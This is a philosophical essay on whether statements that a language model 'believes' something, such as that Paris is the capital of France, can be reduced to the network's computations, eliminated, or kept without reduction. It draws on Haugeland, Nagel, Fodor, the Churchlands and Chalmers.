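# Reduction or Elimination: What to Do with Belief Attributions to Language Models

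## What is at issue when a language model is said to believe something

A belief attribution is a statement that some system believes a proposition. People make such statements about one another, and they now make them about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An engineer can describe the same models without mentioning belief, as sequences of numerical operations that turn text into more text. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how the two descriptions are related. Some want to explain talk of belief in terms of the operations, some want to drop it, and others think we can keep it without such an explanation.

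Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of France, the chatbot answers "Paris", and the user tells a colleague that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France. A printed atlas gives the same answer, and nobody thinks atlases have beliefs. So the user presumably means more than that the chatbot produced the right word.

### How a chatbot comes to answer "Paris"

The numerical description starts with the user's question. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage, the vector for "France" is the same whether the question is about the country's capital or its wine. Millière and Buckner (2026) give a longer version of this description in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

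The vectors then pass through the network's layers. In each layer an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from other tokens, with larger weights where another token matters more to the context. The vector at "France" picks up information from the word "capital" in this way. Artificial neurons take weighted sums of the numbers they receive, apply a simple function to each sum and pass on the result. Training has fixed the weights in those sums beforehand. After the last layer the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

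P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), a model given the input "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" assigns "dog" a probability above 99 per cent. For the question about France, most of the probability would go to "Paris", or to a word like "The" that begins a longer sentence containing the same answer. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

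Strictly speaking, as Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a large language model is only a function that takes in tokens and returns a probability distribution. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and even the sampling of tokens happens outside the model. A simple chatbot adds two loops. The inner loop samples one token after another to make a reply. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies, so that each reply depends on the whole transcript. People use "LLM" for both the function and the chatbot, which causes a good deal of confusion.

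Developers first train a chatbot's network to predict the next token on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but bad at conversation. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", as a quiz sheet would. Developers then train it further on example dialogues and on replies that people have ranked, after which it usually answers the question. Many chatbots can also search the web, so "Paris" may come from a retrieved page. The user's chatbot has no such tools, so "Paris" must come from its weights and the text of the conversation.

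None of this yet explains why the word was "Paris". The same account would fit a network with different weights that answered "Lyon". It describes the form of the calculation, but finding out what a particular calculation achieves requires studying the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, and so it cannot reason. They argue that this inference overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. That seems right, but someone who avoids the fallacy can still doubt that anything the trained network does should be called belief.

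### What the user claims

Philosophers call a state intentional if it is about something. The term doesn't mean "on purpose" here, although intentions are intentional states too. The user attributes to the chatbot a state about Paris and France. Aboutness alone isn't enough for belief, since a road sign that points to Paris is also about Paris.

A belief also has propositional content, meaning that its object is something true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out one standard view, on which propositions are structures built from concepts. The same proposition can be worded in many ways, so a user who says a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital will expect it to answer correctly when asked in French, and to say "no" when asked whether Lyon is the capital. If the chatbot failed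 at these, the user would probably take the remark back.

Belief is one of several attitudes that a system could take to a proposition. Others include desire and supposing something for the sake of argument. Chalmers thinks the difference matters in practice because an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has the war as its goal, even though both states concern the same event. He also distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from active judgements. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations (the numbers that a particular input produces) would encode active judgements.

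Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. It rests on the principle that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a definition of belief that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker built on this principle. Roughly, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. For example, a tourist who wants to see the French capital and believes that it is Paris buys a ticket to Paris.

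The definition mentions desires and other beliefs, so nobody can attribute the Paris belief by itself. The user must also suppose that the chatbot has something like a desire to answer correctly, because the same belief combined with a desire to mislead would produce "Lyon". Goldstein and Levinstein, two philosophers who ask whether ChatGPT has a mind, speak of "LLM folk psychology". The phrase fits because a user who attributes the one belief also treats the chatbot as something whose behavior can be explained by beliefs and desires in general.

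### Talking about the behaviour without settling the question

People who want to discuss what a chatbot will do next often don't want to argue about whether it really believes anything. For such discussions, Chalmers proposes the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes that p if an interpreter using a suitable scheme can make sense of its behaviour by taking it to believe that p.

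Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that belief attributions explain and predict well. In the passages that Congdon (2025) reproduces in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers uses the same condition to define "quasi-belief". He does not offer it as a theory of belief, because most philosophers doubt that the right behaviour is enough for belief. Humans also have quasi-beliefs by this definition, and nearly everyone would add that they have beliefs, so "quasi" does not mean "fake".

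Chalmers grants that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. Congdon objects that a notion this weak fails to separate modern models from ELIZA, a very basic chatbot from the 1960s, which could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. The objection shows that a quasi-belief is not proof of a belief, but it doesn't count against the term, since Chalmers designed the term to leave open whether a system with quasi-beliefs really believes anything.

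Congdon's other worry is stronger. He points out that a model's quasi-beliefs invert at once when it is told to play a villain. Likewise, the chatbot may well answer "Lyon" if the user tells it to play someone hopeless at geography. An interpreter then has to say whether the model, the conversation or the character holds the quasi-belief about Paris. Chalmers attributes it to the thread of a conversation.

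Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set aside whether interpretationism is correct and tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. In one of their three settings, a model receives a patient's data with 16 prompts about chronic kidney disease. Some prompts ask for a probability, others ask for a decision about testing, and others offer a bet at stated odds. If the model acts as though it had one degree of belief about the patient, a single number inferred from some of the responses should predict the rest.

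Quasi-belief attributions largely predicted the held-out responses of highly capable models. Across the three settings, these models' scores for ranking the responses correctly ranged from about 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. Less capable models scored much lower. The test used uncertain yes-or-no questions, which are a narrower and harder kind than asking for the capital of France. Still, every model could have done badly and some did well, so attributing a quasi-belief can be a real prediction that risks being wrong. Smolin and Wilder do not settle whether the better models have beliefs.

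### Reduce, eliminate, or keep without reducing

Three cases from outside AI show what can happen to a description when a lower-level one comes along.

A reduction explains, in lower-level terms, what a higher-level description relies on, and leaves that description in place. (The word covers several things, which the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished.) For example, physicists explained the heat of a bowl of soup by the motion of its molecules. Cooks were still right to call soup hot, since the new theory accounted for what they had been talking about. A reduction of the user's remark would identify states inside the network that carry the content that Paris is the capital of France, and show how they lead to the answer.

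To eliminate belief attributions to language models is to give them up on the grounds that nothing in the system corresponds to them. Chemists gave up the word "phlogiston" for the same reason. In the eighteenth century they used it for a substance that burning things were thought to give off, and they dropped it once Lavoisier had explained burning by oxygen. An eliminativist may still accept talk of belief. Millière and Buckner describe a fictionalist stance on which pretending that models have beliefs makes conversation easier and commits nobody to the beliefs being real.

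Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's database are all money, though they share no interesting physical property. Nobody concludes from this that money doesn't exist, or expects a physicist to say what it is made of. Those who want to keep belief attributions without reducing them think of belief in the same way. On this view, when a user says that a chatbot believes something, the remark is true if the chatbot's behaviour has the right pattern, whatever arrangement of numbers underlies it.

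Reducers and keepers can both accept that the user spoke truly. They would disagree, though, if researchers studied the network thoroughly and found no state, however spread out, that carries the content about Paris, only unrelated tricks that happen to yield sensible answers. The reducer would have to withdraw the attribution, but the keeper wouldn't as long as the answers stayed sensible. Theories of belief also differ on whether belief requires such a state. *AI Wellbeing* orders them by how much they require of the believer's internal structure. Dispositionalism (Stalnaker's kind of view) and interpretationism require the least, and representationalism, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role, requires the most.

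### Humans, machines and consciousness

Anyone who proposes to eliminate belief attributions has to specify whether they mean to do so globally, for everyone including humans, or locally, for language models only. Patricia and Paul Churchland, the best-known critics of folk psychology, focused on humans, and Chalmers reports that they stressed how crude the terms "belief" and "desire" are. Chalmers notes that someone could find elimination especially plausible for AI, whatever its merits for humans, because AI systems differ so much from humans.

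*AI and World Models* (2026) states local eliminativism bluntly: "the only thing that happens inside an LLM computer is digital electronics". It argues that an account of the electronics is complete, so the model has no beliefs, and people who talk to it wrongly assume that it has mental states like a person's. But a complete account of a brain in terms of cells and chemistry would presumably not mention beliefs either. If a complete lower-level account were enough to rule out beliefs, it would rule them out in people too, and the eliminativism would be global. To stay local, the argument needs to identify something else that people have and language models lack. Chalmers lists consciousness, free will, concepts and understanding as candidates.

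Consciousness needs separate treatment because it is easily confused with belief. *AI and World Models* denies beliefs, feelings, consciousness and intelligence in a single sentence. The opposite impression also tends to combine these attributes. Shanahan (2025) observes that as models improve, even users who know how they work find it harder to resist the feeling of interacting with another mind. The user's remark about Paris is much narrower. In *The content and epistemology of phenomenal belief*, Chalmers (2003) makes the usual distinction between experiences, which are characterized by what it is like to have them, and beliefs, which are characterized by their propositional content. A chatbot could in principle have states with the right content without having any experiences.

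The sleeper who still believes that Paris is the capital of France gives some support to this separation, since the belief persists with no conscious thought of Paris. But sleepers wake up, so the example leaves open whether something that is never conscious could believe anything. Some philosophers think it couldn't. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, defends the view that phenomenal consciousness is the basis of intentionality, so that without experience there would be no intentionality. According to *AI Wellbeing*, some dispositionalists also count dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. If views like these are correct, nobody can establish that the chatbot believes anything about Paris without first establishing that it is conscious, and researchers who don't want to wait for that have good reason to attribute only quasi-belief.

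## Haugeland's kinds of explanation and reduction

Philosophers who ask whether belief reduces to something else usually take their idea of reduction from physics. The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) thought the study of the mind needed a different one. Many psychologists of the 1970s described thinking as a kind of computation, and he wanted to know what sort of science they were doing. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978), he described cognitivism as roughly the position that only internal "cognitive processes", meaning rational thought in a very broad sense, can explain intelligent behaviour.

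According to Haugeland, cognitivists interpret the states they study as representing something, and they don't rely on equations as physicists do. They need not be reductionists, but their theories allow a form of reduction that other sciences lack. If anyone can reduce the user's remark that the chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France, the reduction will probably take this form.

### Laws, structures and systems

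A stone dropped from 20 metres hits the ground after about two seconds. A physicist explains this by deriving it from the law that a falling body covers a distance h = ½gt² in time t. The time is therefore t = √(2h/g), which is 2.02 seconds when g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Haugeland calls this style of explanation "derivational-nomological" ("nomological" means "relating to laws"). The laws are equations between quantities, and the explanation is a mathematical derivation from them.

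Haugeland calls an explanation morphological when it appeals to a structure and to a simple ability of the elements that make it up. His example, which hardly needs an equation, is the explanation of how a bent bundle of optical fibres carries a picture from one end to the other. The bundle contains thousands of thin fibres, and each carries light along its length. Because the fibres have the same arrangement at both ends, each one delivers its dot of light to the right place, and the dots form the picture.

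A car engine needs a different kind of explanation. A pump delivers fuel, a spark plug ignites it at the right moment, a piston turns the push of the burning gas into motion, and valves let the exhaust out. Each part has its own job and can do it only if the others do theirs. Haugeland calls an explanation systematic when it explains an ability by this kind of organised cooperation. Removing the spark plug from a single-cylinder engine stops the whole engine, whereas cutting one fibre in the bundle removes only one dot from the picture.

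Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, had already described a similar style of explanation, in which one explains what a complicated system can do by breaking the ability into simpler ones. For example, a factory can make cars because each worker on its assembly line can do something much easier than making a car.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a part, and Haugeland later offered definitions, which the blog post *Haugeland on Systems* sets out. A component is a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only at interfaces. An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. According to the post, these definitions may work well for some electronic systems but do much worse for some biological ones. A trained neural network is an awkward case because it runs on electronics, but nobody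 designed its internal division of labour.

Real parts also do their jobs imperfectly. *Marr's Three Levels*, which discusses how to explain complex systems through the roles of their parts, gives the example of a device that adds. An engineer can safely call it an adder if it goes wrong only for astronomically large numbers, but it probably isn't one if it goes wrong for anything above 7. There may be no general rule for how much error is too much, and the same uncertainty will come up for any part of a network that supposedly looks up capitals.

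### Explaining what the first explanation took for granted

Every explanation relies on something it doesn't explain. The physicist's relied on the law of falling bodies, the account of the bundle on the fact that fibres carry light, and the mechanic's on the fact that a spark plug makes sparks. For Haugeland, to reduce an explanation is to explain what it relies on, so a reduction takes a different form for each style of explanation.

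The law of falling bodies can be derived from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. An optical fibre carries light because a ray that meets the inner wall at a shallow angle bounces back into the glass. A spark plug works because a high voltage across a small gap makes a spark. None of these explanations is a reason to stop talking about falling bodies, fibres or spark plugs.

A systematic explanation can break a system into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, over several rounds. One of the examples in Haugeland's paper is a program that plays chess. A programmer might explain such a program's play by saying that one part lists the legal moves, another scores the position each move leads to, and another picks the move with the best score. The scoring part has parts of its own, such as one that counts the remaining pieces. After enough rounds, the programmer reaches parts that only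 add two digits.

So far the programmer has described every part by what its states mean, using words such as "move", "score" and "digit" rather than physical quantities such as voltage. The last step connects these meanings to physics, for example by explaining how a circuit that runs on voltages can add. Suppose the circuit has two input wires and two output wires, and an engineer counts a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Some transistors put a high voltage on the right-hand output wire when exactly one input is high, and others put a high voltage on the left-hand output wire when both inputs are high. If the engineer reads the output wires as a binary number, they give the sum of the inputs. One high input produces 01, which is one, and two high inputs produce 10, which is two.

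Haugeland thought this form of reduction was peculiar to cognitive science. The engineer has shown that, under one consistent interpretation, the circuit's causal processes follow the rules of arithmetic, but has not derived arithmetic from the laws of electricity. In the essay *Semantic Engines* (1981), Haugeland traced the computational view of thought back to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "Reasoning is but reckoning". The idea caught on three centuries later, when electronic computers showed that a purely physical device could reckon.

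John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, commented on the paper before it came out. In *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1977), he agreed that systematic explanations are required. He was less impressed by the absence of equations, since biologists don't mainly use equations to describe digestion or the habits of bees either. He suggested that reductions form a continuum. The reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics is at one end, because a physicist who knows the lower-level theory can, in practice, deduce whatever they want to know about the higher-level one. The reduction of computers to gates and latches, the simple circuits that process and store digits, is in the middle. Someone may know all about these circuits and still lack the knowledge they need about computers. At the other extreme, strings of beads can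 represent numbers, but an expert on beads may be baffled by Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved in 1977.

McCarthy's continuum helps explain why we learn little about why a chatbot said "Paris" from a complete list of its numerical operations. The list corresponds to the gates and latches. An engineer could use it to recompute the answer but still wouldn't know which of the billions of multiplications had to do with France.

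### Bridge laws and multiple realisation

The classic account of reduction, from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), suits explanations that derive things from laws. On this account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. The two theories usually use different terms, so the derivation also needs "bridge laws" that connect those terms.

The textbook case is the behaviour of gases. Experimenters had found that the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a thin gas obey the law pV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The theory of moving molecules doesn't mention temperature. From the way molecules bounce off the walls of a container, it gives

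pV = ⅔NE

where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule's movement through space. To get from here to the experimenters' law, a physicist needs a bridge law saying that E = (3/2)kT. Substituting this for E turns ⅔NE into NkT, and the old law follows from the new theory.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) attacked the idea that every science should end up this way. He granted that the molecular theory of heat and the physical explanation of the chemical bond count in its favour. But he noted that science has produced new specialised disciplines at least as often as it has reduced old ones, and he offered an explanation for why they last. A law in economics might say that events of kind A lead to events of kind B. To reduce it, an economist would need bridge laws that pair A with one physical kind and B with another. But if A is making a payment, the physical side has to include handing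 over coins, signing cheques, changing an entry in a database and whatever else people may one day use. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. An economist could join all the items with "or", but Fodor denied that such a list picks out a physical kind, so the statement connecting it with payments wouldn't be a law.

Neural networks provide an unusually simple example. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their incoming and outgoing connections, many weights change position, but the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and layers in large language models have thousands of neurons. So no bridge law can tie the belief about Paris to particular numbers in particular positions.

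A reducer can easily answer this by describing the network in a way that ignores the order of the neurons. Networks that started from different random weights, or that have different numbers of layers, are harder to handle because they may compute the same answers in different ways. The reducer would then need the list with "or" in it again.

The Churchlands and other defenders of reduction answer that Fodor asks for too much. Temperature has more than one realisation. In a gas the molecules fly about, in a solid they vibrate in place, and even a space that contains only radiation can have a temperature. Physicists gave a separate reduction for each kind of case instead of concluding that temperature resists reduction. On this view, a researcher could reduce the quasi-beliefs of one model without accounting for people or other models. The reply is a good one, but someone who compares a chatbot's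 belief about Paris with a colleague's wants to say that the two have something in common, and a reduction that covers only one model can't explain what that is.

A systematic reduction avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't need a law that covers every case. A mechanic can explain how a petrol engine ignites its fuel without accounting for diesel engines, which have no spark plugs. Both engines have some way of making the fuel burn at the right moment, and the mechanic can describe what they share by naming that function.

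### Dependence without identity

Fodor gave up pairing kinds with kinds, but he still held that each individual payment is some physical event. Many philosophers say the same about beliefs. On this view, a person's belief on a particular day is a particular state of that person's brain, even if no law connects beliefs of that kind with brain states of that kind. In *Weak Supervenience* (1982), Haugeland argued that someone can think the world is entirely physical without accepting even this.

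Haugeland thought such a person needs only the claim that the world couldn't have been different mentally without being different physically. Philosophers now usually call this "global supervenience" and use Haugeland's phrase for something else. The dependence runs in one direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* points out that neurons or circuits can differ without any mental or computational difference.

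Waves on a pond show how one thing can depend on another in this way without being identical to any part of it. When two waves meet, they pass through each other. While they overlap, each bit of water makes a single movement, and the height of the surface is the sum of the heights that the two waves would have had separately. The moving water can't be divided into one part that is the first wave and another that is the second. A mathematician can write the surface as a sum of two terms, but neither term describes how any actual water moves. Still, the movements of the water over time determine everything about the waves.

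The claim is modest, since it rules out only a mental difference with no physical difference anywhere. Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, complained that it allows for a world in which nobody has a mind and which differs physically from ours only by an extra molecule in Saturn's rings. It also leaves open how the mental depends on the physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* lists some possibilities, including logic, causal laws, constitution and even identity.

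Even an eliminativist can accept weak supervenience. If nothing has beliefs, then physically identical worlds trivially don't differ in beliefs. So Haugeland's argument shows that people can keep belief attributions, refuse to identify each belief with a physical state, and still be physicalists, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep the attributions. Haugeland later looked for such a reason in the idea of a real pattern.

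### From smooth reduction to outright replacement

Nagel's account makes reduction look like a matter of all or nothing, since the old laws either follow from the new ones or don't. Paul Churchland pointed out that the old laws are often slightly false, and nobody can validly derive a false law from true ones. What physicists can derive is a close copy. Newton's formula for momentum is mass times velocity, mv. Einstein's is

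mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For an airliner the two formulas differ by less than one part in a trillion. For a particle moving at nine tenths of the speed of light, Newton's gives less than half the right answer.

*Explanatory Pluralism* (2013) uses the label "New Wave" for theorists who take such cases as their model, and stresses that many successful reductions involve only an approximate match. Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986) arranges the cases along a continuum. Temperature is near the smooth end, because the old gas law survived almost intact. Newton's mechanics is somewhere in the middle, since physicists kept the formulas for everyday speeds but corrected their beliefs about space, time and mass. At the far end, nothing in the new theory resembles the old one, and scientists replace the old theory, as they did with caloric, a fluid that chemists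 once believed flowed from hot things into cold ones. The theory of moving molecules that replaced caloric kept temperature, so one piece of science can reduce one everyday or scientific notion and eliminate a related one.

On this picture, reduction and elimination differ in degree, according to how much of the old description survives in the new one. McCarthy's continuum instead orders reductions by how much a person can work out about the higher level from knowledge of the lower. Arithmetic is at the hard end of McCarthy's continuum, but no study of beads has ever corrected a theorem about numbers. So even if nobody can work out a chatbot's beliefs from its weights, that alone doesn't put belief attributions close to caloric on the continuum from reduction to elimination.

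*Explanatory Pluralism* adds an objection to the New Wave by arguing that a poor match between two theories doesn't by itself show that one of them should be eliminated, because it also matters what levels they belong to and which came first. Caloric and moving molecules were competing answers to the same question, and the later one replaced the earlier. Physiology and chemistry are contemporary theories at different levels, and nobody has to choose between them. Belief attributions and numerical descriptions of a network look more like physiology and chemistry. An eliminativist can reply that belief attributions do have competitors at their own level, such as the claim that a chatbot imitates the sort of text it was trained on. That reply is fair, but the eliminativist then has to defend the competitor and can't rest the case on the network's arithmetic.

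Replacing an explanation that works by parts is like opening a machine and finding that the supposed parts don't do anything. In the late eighteenth century, a chess-playing automaton called the Turk toured Europe. Its operators opened the cabinet to let audiences see the clockwork inside, but it was only for show, and a person hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. Audiences were right that the Turk could play good chess but wrong about how it did so. Someone who eliminates belief attributions to a chatbot can similarly accept that it names capitals correctly.

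### What each reduction would require of the chatbot

Haugeland developed his typology decades before large language models existed, and there seems to be no published work applying it to them. The application to the Paris example that follows is therefore new. Its nearest precedent is a chapter by the philosopher John Sutton in *Perspectives on Cognitive Science*, edited by Slezak, Caelli and Clark (1995). Sutton's chapter deals with the small neural networks of that time.

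Sutton adopted a list of levels from the philosopher Andy Clark (a different Clark from the editor). At the numerical level, equations describe the activity of the network's units and how its weights change as it learns. Above that, researchers can average the activity that each class of input produces and check which averages lie close together, which reveals the categories the network has formed. They can also describe a network as if it followed rules, although this tends to break down when the network has too little time or the problem is badly posed. The last level is common-sense psychology, whose words have no obvious separate counterparts in such a network because each corresponds to activity across a large set of units. Throughout, the researchers trained the network first and worked out afterwards what it was doing.

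Clark held that a level of description is legitimate if it is interesting and useful. Sutton found this too generous, because he wanted to know why higher-level explanations work and how a belief could cause anything. He proposed a weak reducibility requirement that he thought both Fodor and the eliminativists could accept.

A reduction by bridge laws would meet that requirement in the strictest way. It would start from a law of folk psychology, roughly that anyone who believes Paris is the capital of France, and wants to answer correctly, says "Paris" when asked. Researchers would have to find a numerical condition on the weights and activations that holds exactly when the chatbot has the belief, and another for the desire. They would then have to prove from the network's arithmetic that "Paris" gets a high probability whenever both conditions hold. The conditions would have to work for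 questions in French as well as English, and settle whether a chatbot has the belief while playing a person who is bad at geography. Computing the probability of "Paris" from the weights and the question wouldn't be a reduction, because that computation derives the answer without mentioning belief.

A morphological reduction would show that the ability comes from the structure of the network, with all the elements doing the same simple thing side by side. An associative memory is a good model of how this could work. Suppose each country and each capital has its own vector, and someone builds a single grid of weights W by multiplying each capital's vector by its country's and adding up the results:

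W = v(Paris)k(France)ᵀ + v(Madrid)k(Spain)ᵀ + …

k stands for a country's vector, v for a capital's, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a grid of the same size as W. If the country vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by k(France) gives exactly v(Paris), because the other terms are zero. If they aren't quite at right angles, the result also includes a little of other capitals' vectors, such as v(Madrid).

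Every weight in W may contribute to every capital, so one can't remove Paris by deleting a few weights that store it alone. Haugeland was interested in holograms for a related reason. Some neuroscientists of the 1970s thought that the brain might store memories as a hologram stores a scene, with the whole picture spread over the whole plate. Such a brain could recognise things without any parts that reason about them. One can say that a memory like W contains a state with the content that Paris is the capital of France, and identify that state with the first term of the sum. One can also deny this, since the term, like one of the two waves on the pond, doesn't correspond to any actual weight. A reducer who wants to use this kind of explanation has to defend the first view, perhaps by showing that subtracting the term stops the network from recalling Paris and changes nothing else.

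A systematic reduction would need parts with different jobs. One might identify the country in question, another detect that the user wants a capital, a third use both to retrieve the city, and a fourth produce the city's name in the right language. If researchers replaced the network's message about France with the one it produces for Spain, the answer should change to "Madrid". If they disabled the part that retrieves cities, the chatbot should fail when asked in French too, and should stop rejecting Lyon as the capital.

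These parts needn't coincide with the layers that engineers built, and they may not satisfy Haugeland's definition of a component. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so later layers get a running total of the earlier layers' outputs. That doesn't look much like a simple point of contact between two parts. The example of the faulty adder also applies here. A part that retrieves the right city for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Which city is France governed from?" would be a poor candidate for the part that holds the belief.

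If researchers found all these parts, they would have explained how the chatbot names capitals, but having a belief involves more than that. A belief about Paris should also affect how the chatbot helps a user plan a visit to the French parliament. If the chatbot is playing the person who is hopeless at geography, a reducer would hope to find the retrieved city still present inside the network while another part steers the answer towards "Lyon". That would give the reducer grounds for separating what the chatbot believes from what it says in the role.

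The step from meanings to numbers is harder here than it was for the chess program, whose programmer chose how to represent a move. Nobody chose how a language model should represent France, so researchers have to discover the interpretation. The same interpretation has to work for many questions, including ones they didn't use to find it, because a person who may change the interpretation for every question can read Paris into any list of numbers.

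The further step from numbers to voltages is easy to explain, since chip designers have worked it out. But it raises a problem for *AI and World Models*, which claimed that nothing happens inside a language model except digital electronics. The numbers are already an interpretation of the voltages, so anyone who takes that claim strictly has to deny both that the computer multiplies and that it believes anything.

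Perhaps researchers will find none of this, only a set of unrelated tricks. Weak supervenience would still hold. A second copy with the same weights, conversation and random draws in sampling would give the same answers, so no belief would exist independently of the machinery. Clark could keep the belief attribution for as long as it was useful. Sutton would ask why it worked so well if the tricks were unrelated. An eliminativist would say that the chatbot is like the Turk, but to support this they would need a rival explanation that predicts the answers better than the belief does, including those in French and those about Lyon.

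## The case for eliminating belief attributions

The best-known arguments for elimination are about people. If they succeed, it is a mistake to say that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France, and it is equally a mistake to say this of a geography teacher. Local eliminativists want to avoid that result, so they need an objection to belief attributions that applies to the chatbot and not to the teacher. The global arguments, which apply to both, are more developed, and one of them is about neural networks.

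### Folk psychology as a theory that could be false

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that everyday talk about beliefs and desires is an empirical theory, and quite probably a false one. People predict one another's behaviour all day long. Churchland thought they could do this only by relying on rough laws, even if they never put the laws into words. One of his examples, in plain English, is:

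If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then they believe that q.

Someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will normally believe that q, although this law has exceptions for people who are confused or distracted. For example, a tourist who believes that Paris is the capital of France, and that if Paris is the capital then the French parliament meets there, will normally believe that the parliament meets in Paris.

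Churchland noticed that physicists' laws have the same form. "Has a mass of n kilograms" describes an object once a number replaces n, just as "believes that p" describes a person once a sentence replaces p. Newton's second law, by which a force f accelerates an object of mass m at f/m, relies on a relation between numbers, while the law about the tourist relies on a logical relation between propositions.

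On this view, nobody directly observes a belief, even one of their own. The claim that other people have beliefs is a hypothesis, which is reasonable because it explains their behavior better than rival hypotheses do. People who look inward and report a belief are applying the same theory to themselves. They may feel certain and still be wrong, like the ancient stargazers who were sure they saw the sphere of the heavens turning.

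Churchland then argued that the theory explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He thought learning was especially hard for it to explain. If learning consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, an infant must be able to do this before learning anything, yet this is itself a skill that people learn.

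Folk psychology's history didn't impress Churchland either. People once explained the weather by the anger of the wind, but over two or three thousand years they have stopped explaining anything except the higher animals this way. Even there, he wrote, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. Meanwhile physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown into a single connected account of the human animal that doesn't mention beliefs or desires. He concluded that folk psychology is a "serious candidate for outright elimination", but he said the facts supported nothing stronger, and he did not rule out a successful reduction.

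Functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. They argued that if a belief is whatever plays a certain role, discoveries about brain tissue can't show that there are no beliefs. Churchland replied that the same defense could have saved alchemy or phlogiston. Alchemists held that metals are shiny and melt when heated because a spirit called mercury inhabits them. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as the state of reflecting light, melting when heated and so on, and said that atoms were irrelevant.

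The story is a good reply to people who think an abstract definition protects beliefs from all criticism. It doesn't show that beliefs are like the alchemists' spirits, because that depends on how well the two theories work.

### Good predictions and no replacement

Churchland himself said that alchemists owed what control they had more to skills learned as apprentices than to their theory. He conceded that folk psychology is different, and that ordinary people predict one another "with a facility and success that is remarkable". Suppose a colleague says on Tuesday that she will be at the Gare du Nord at noon on Friday. Anyone who hears this can predict fairly reliably where she will be on Friday, which no neuroscientist could do from a scan of her brain.

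This is the main reply to Churchland, and his list of what folk psychology fails to explain does little to weaken it. It isn't obvious that a theory of belief should explain sleep or catching a ball, any more than economics should explain earthquakes. Learning and memory are fairer tests because they involve belief directly, but a theory can be incomplete about them without being false about everything else.

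The charge of stagnation also looks weaker now than when it was made. Chalmers mentions credences and utilities, the numerical counterparts of belief and desire, as a possibly more scientific way to understand action, and Sophocles had nothing like them. Smolin and Wilder used degrees of belief to predict how language models would respond to medical questions. The accuracy they reported for the more capable models is higher than anyone ever achieved by attributing anger to the wind, the practice an eliminativist may think people have returned to when they attribute beliefs to chatbots.

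Eliminativists also need a replacement for folk psychology. Churchland imagined some candidates. In one, a future neuroscience describes a person's state as a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions, and a sentence is only a flat projection of it. In another, people wear implants that connect their brains directly. He estimated that the fibres joining the two halves of a human brain carry at least 200 million bits per second and that spoken English carries fewer than 500, so people with such implants might give up speech. He offered these as speculations to make the familiar picture easier to question, and nobody has since produced a theory that can do what folk psychology does.

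Failure to reduce folk psychology to neuroscience wouldn't fill this gap. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues that classical genetics has failed to reduce to molecular genetics and that this is no reason to eliminate it. The example is disputable, because other philosophers count genes among the successes of reduction, but it seems right that a theory that works well but hasn't been reduced is in a better position than one that works badly.

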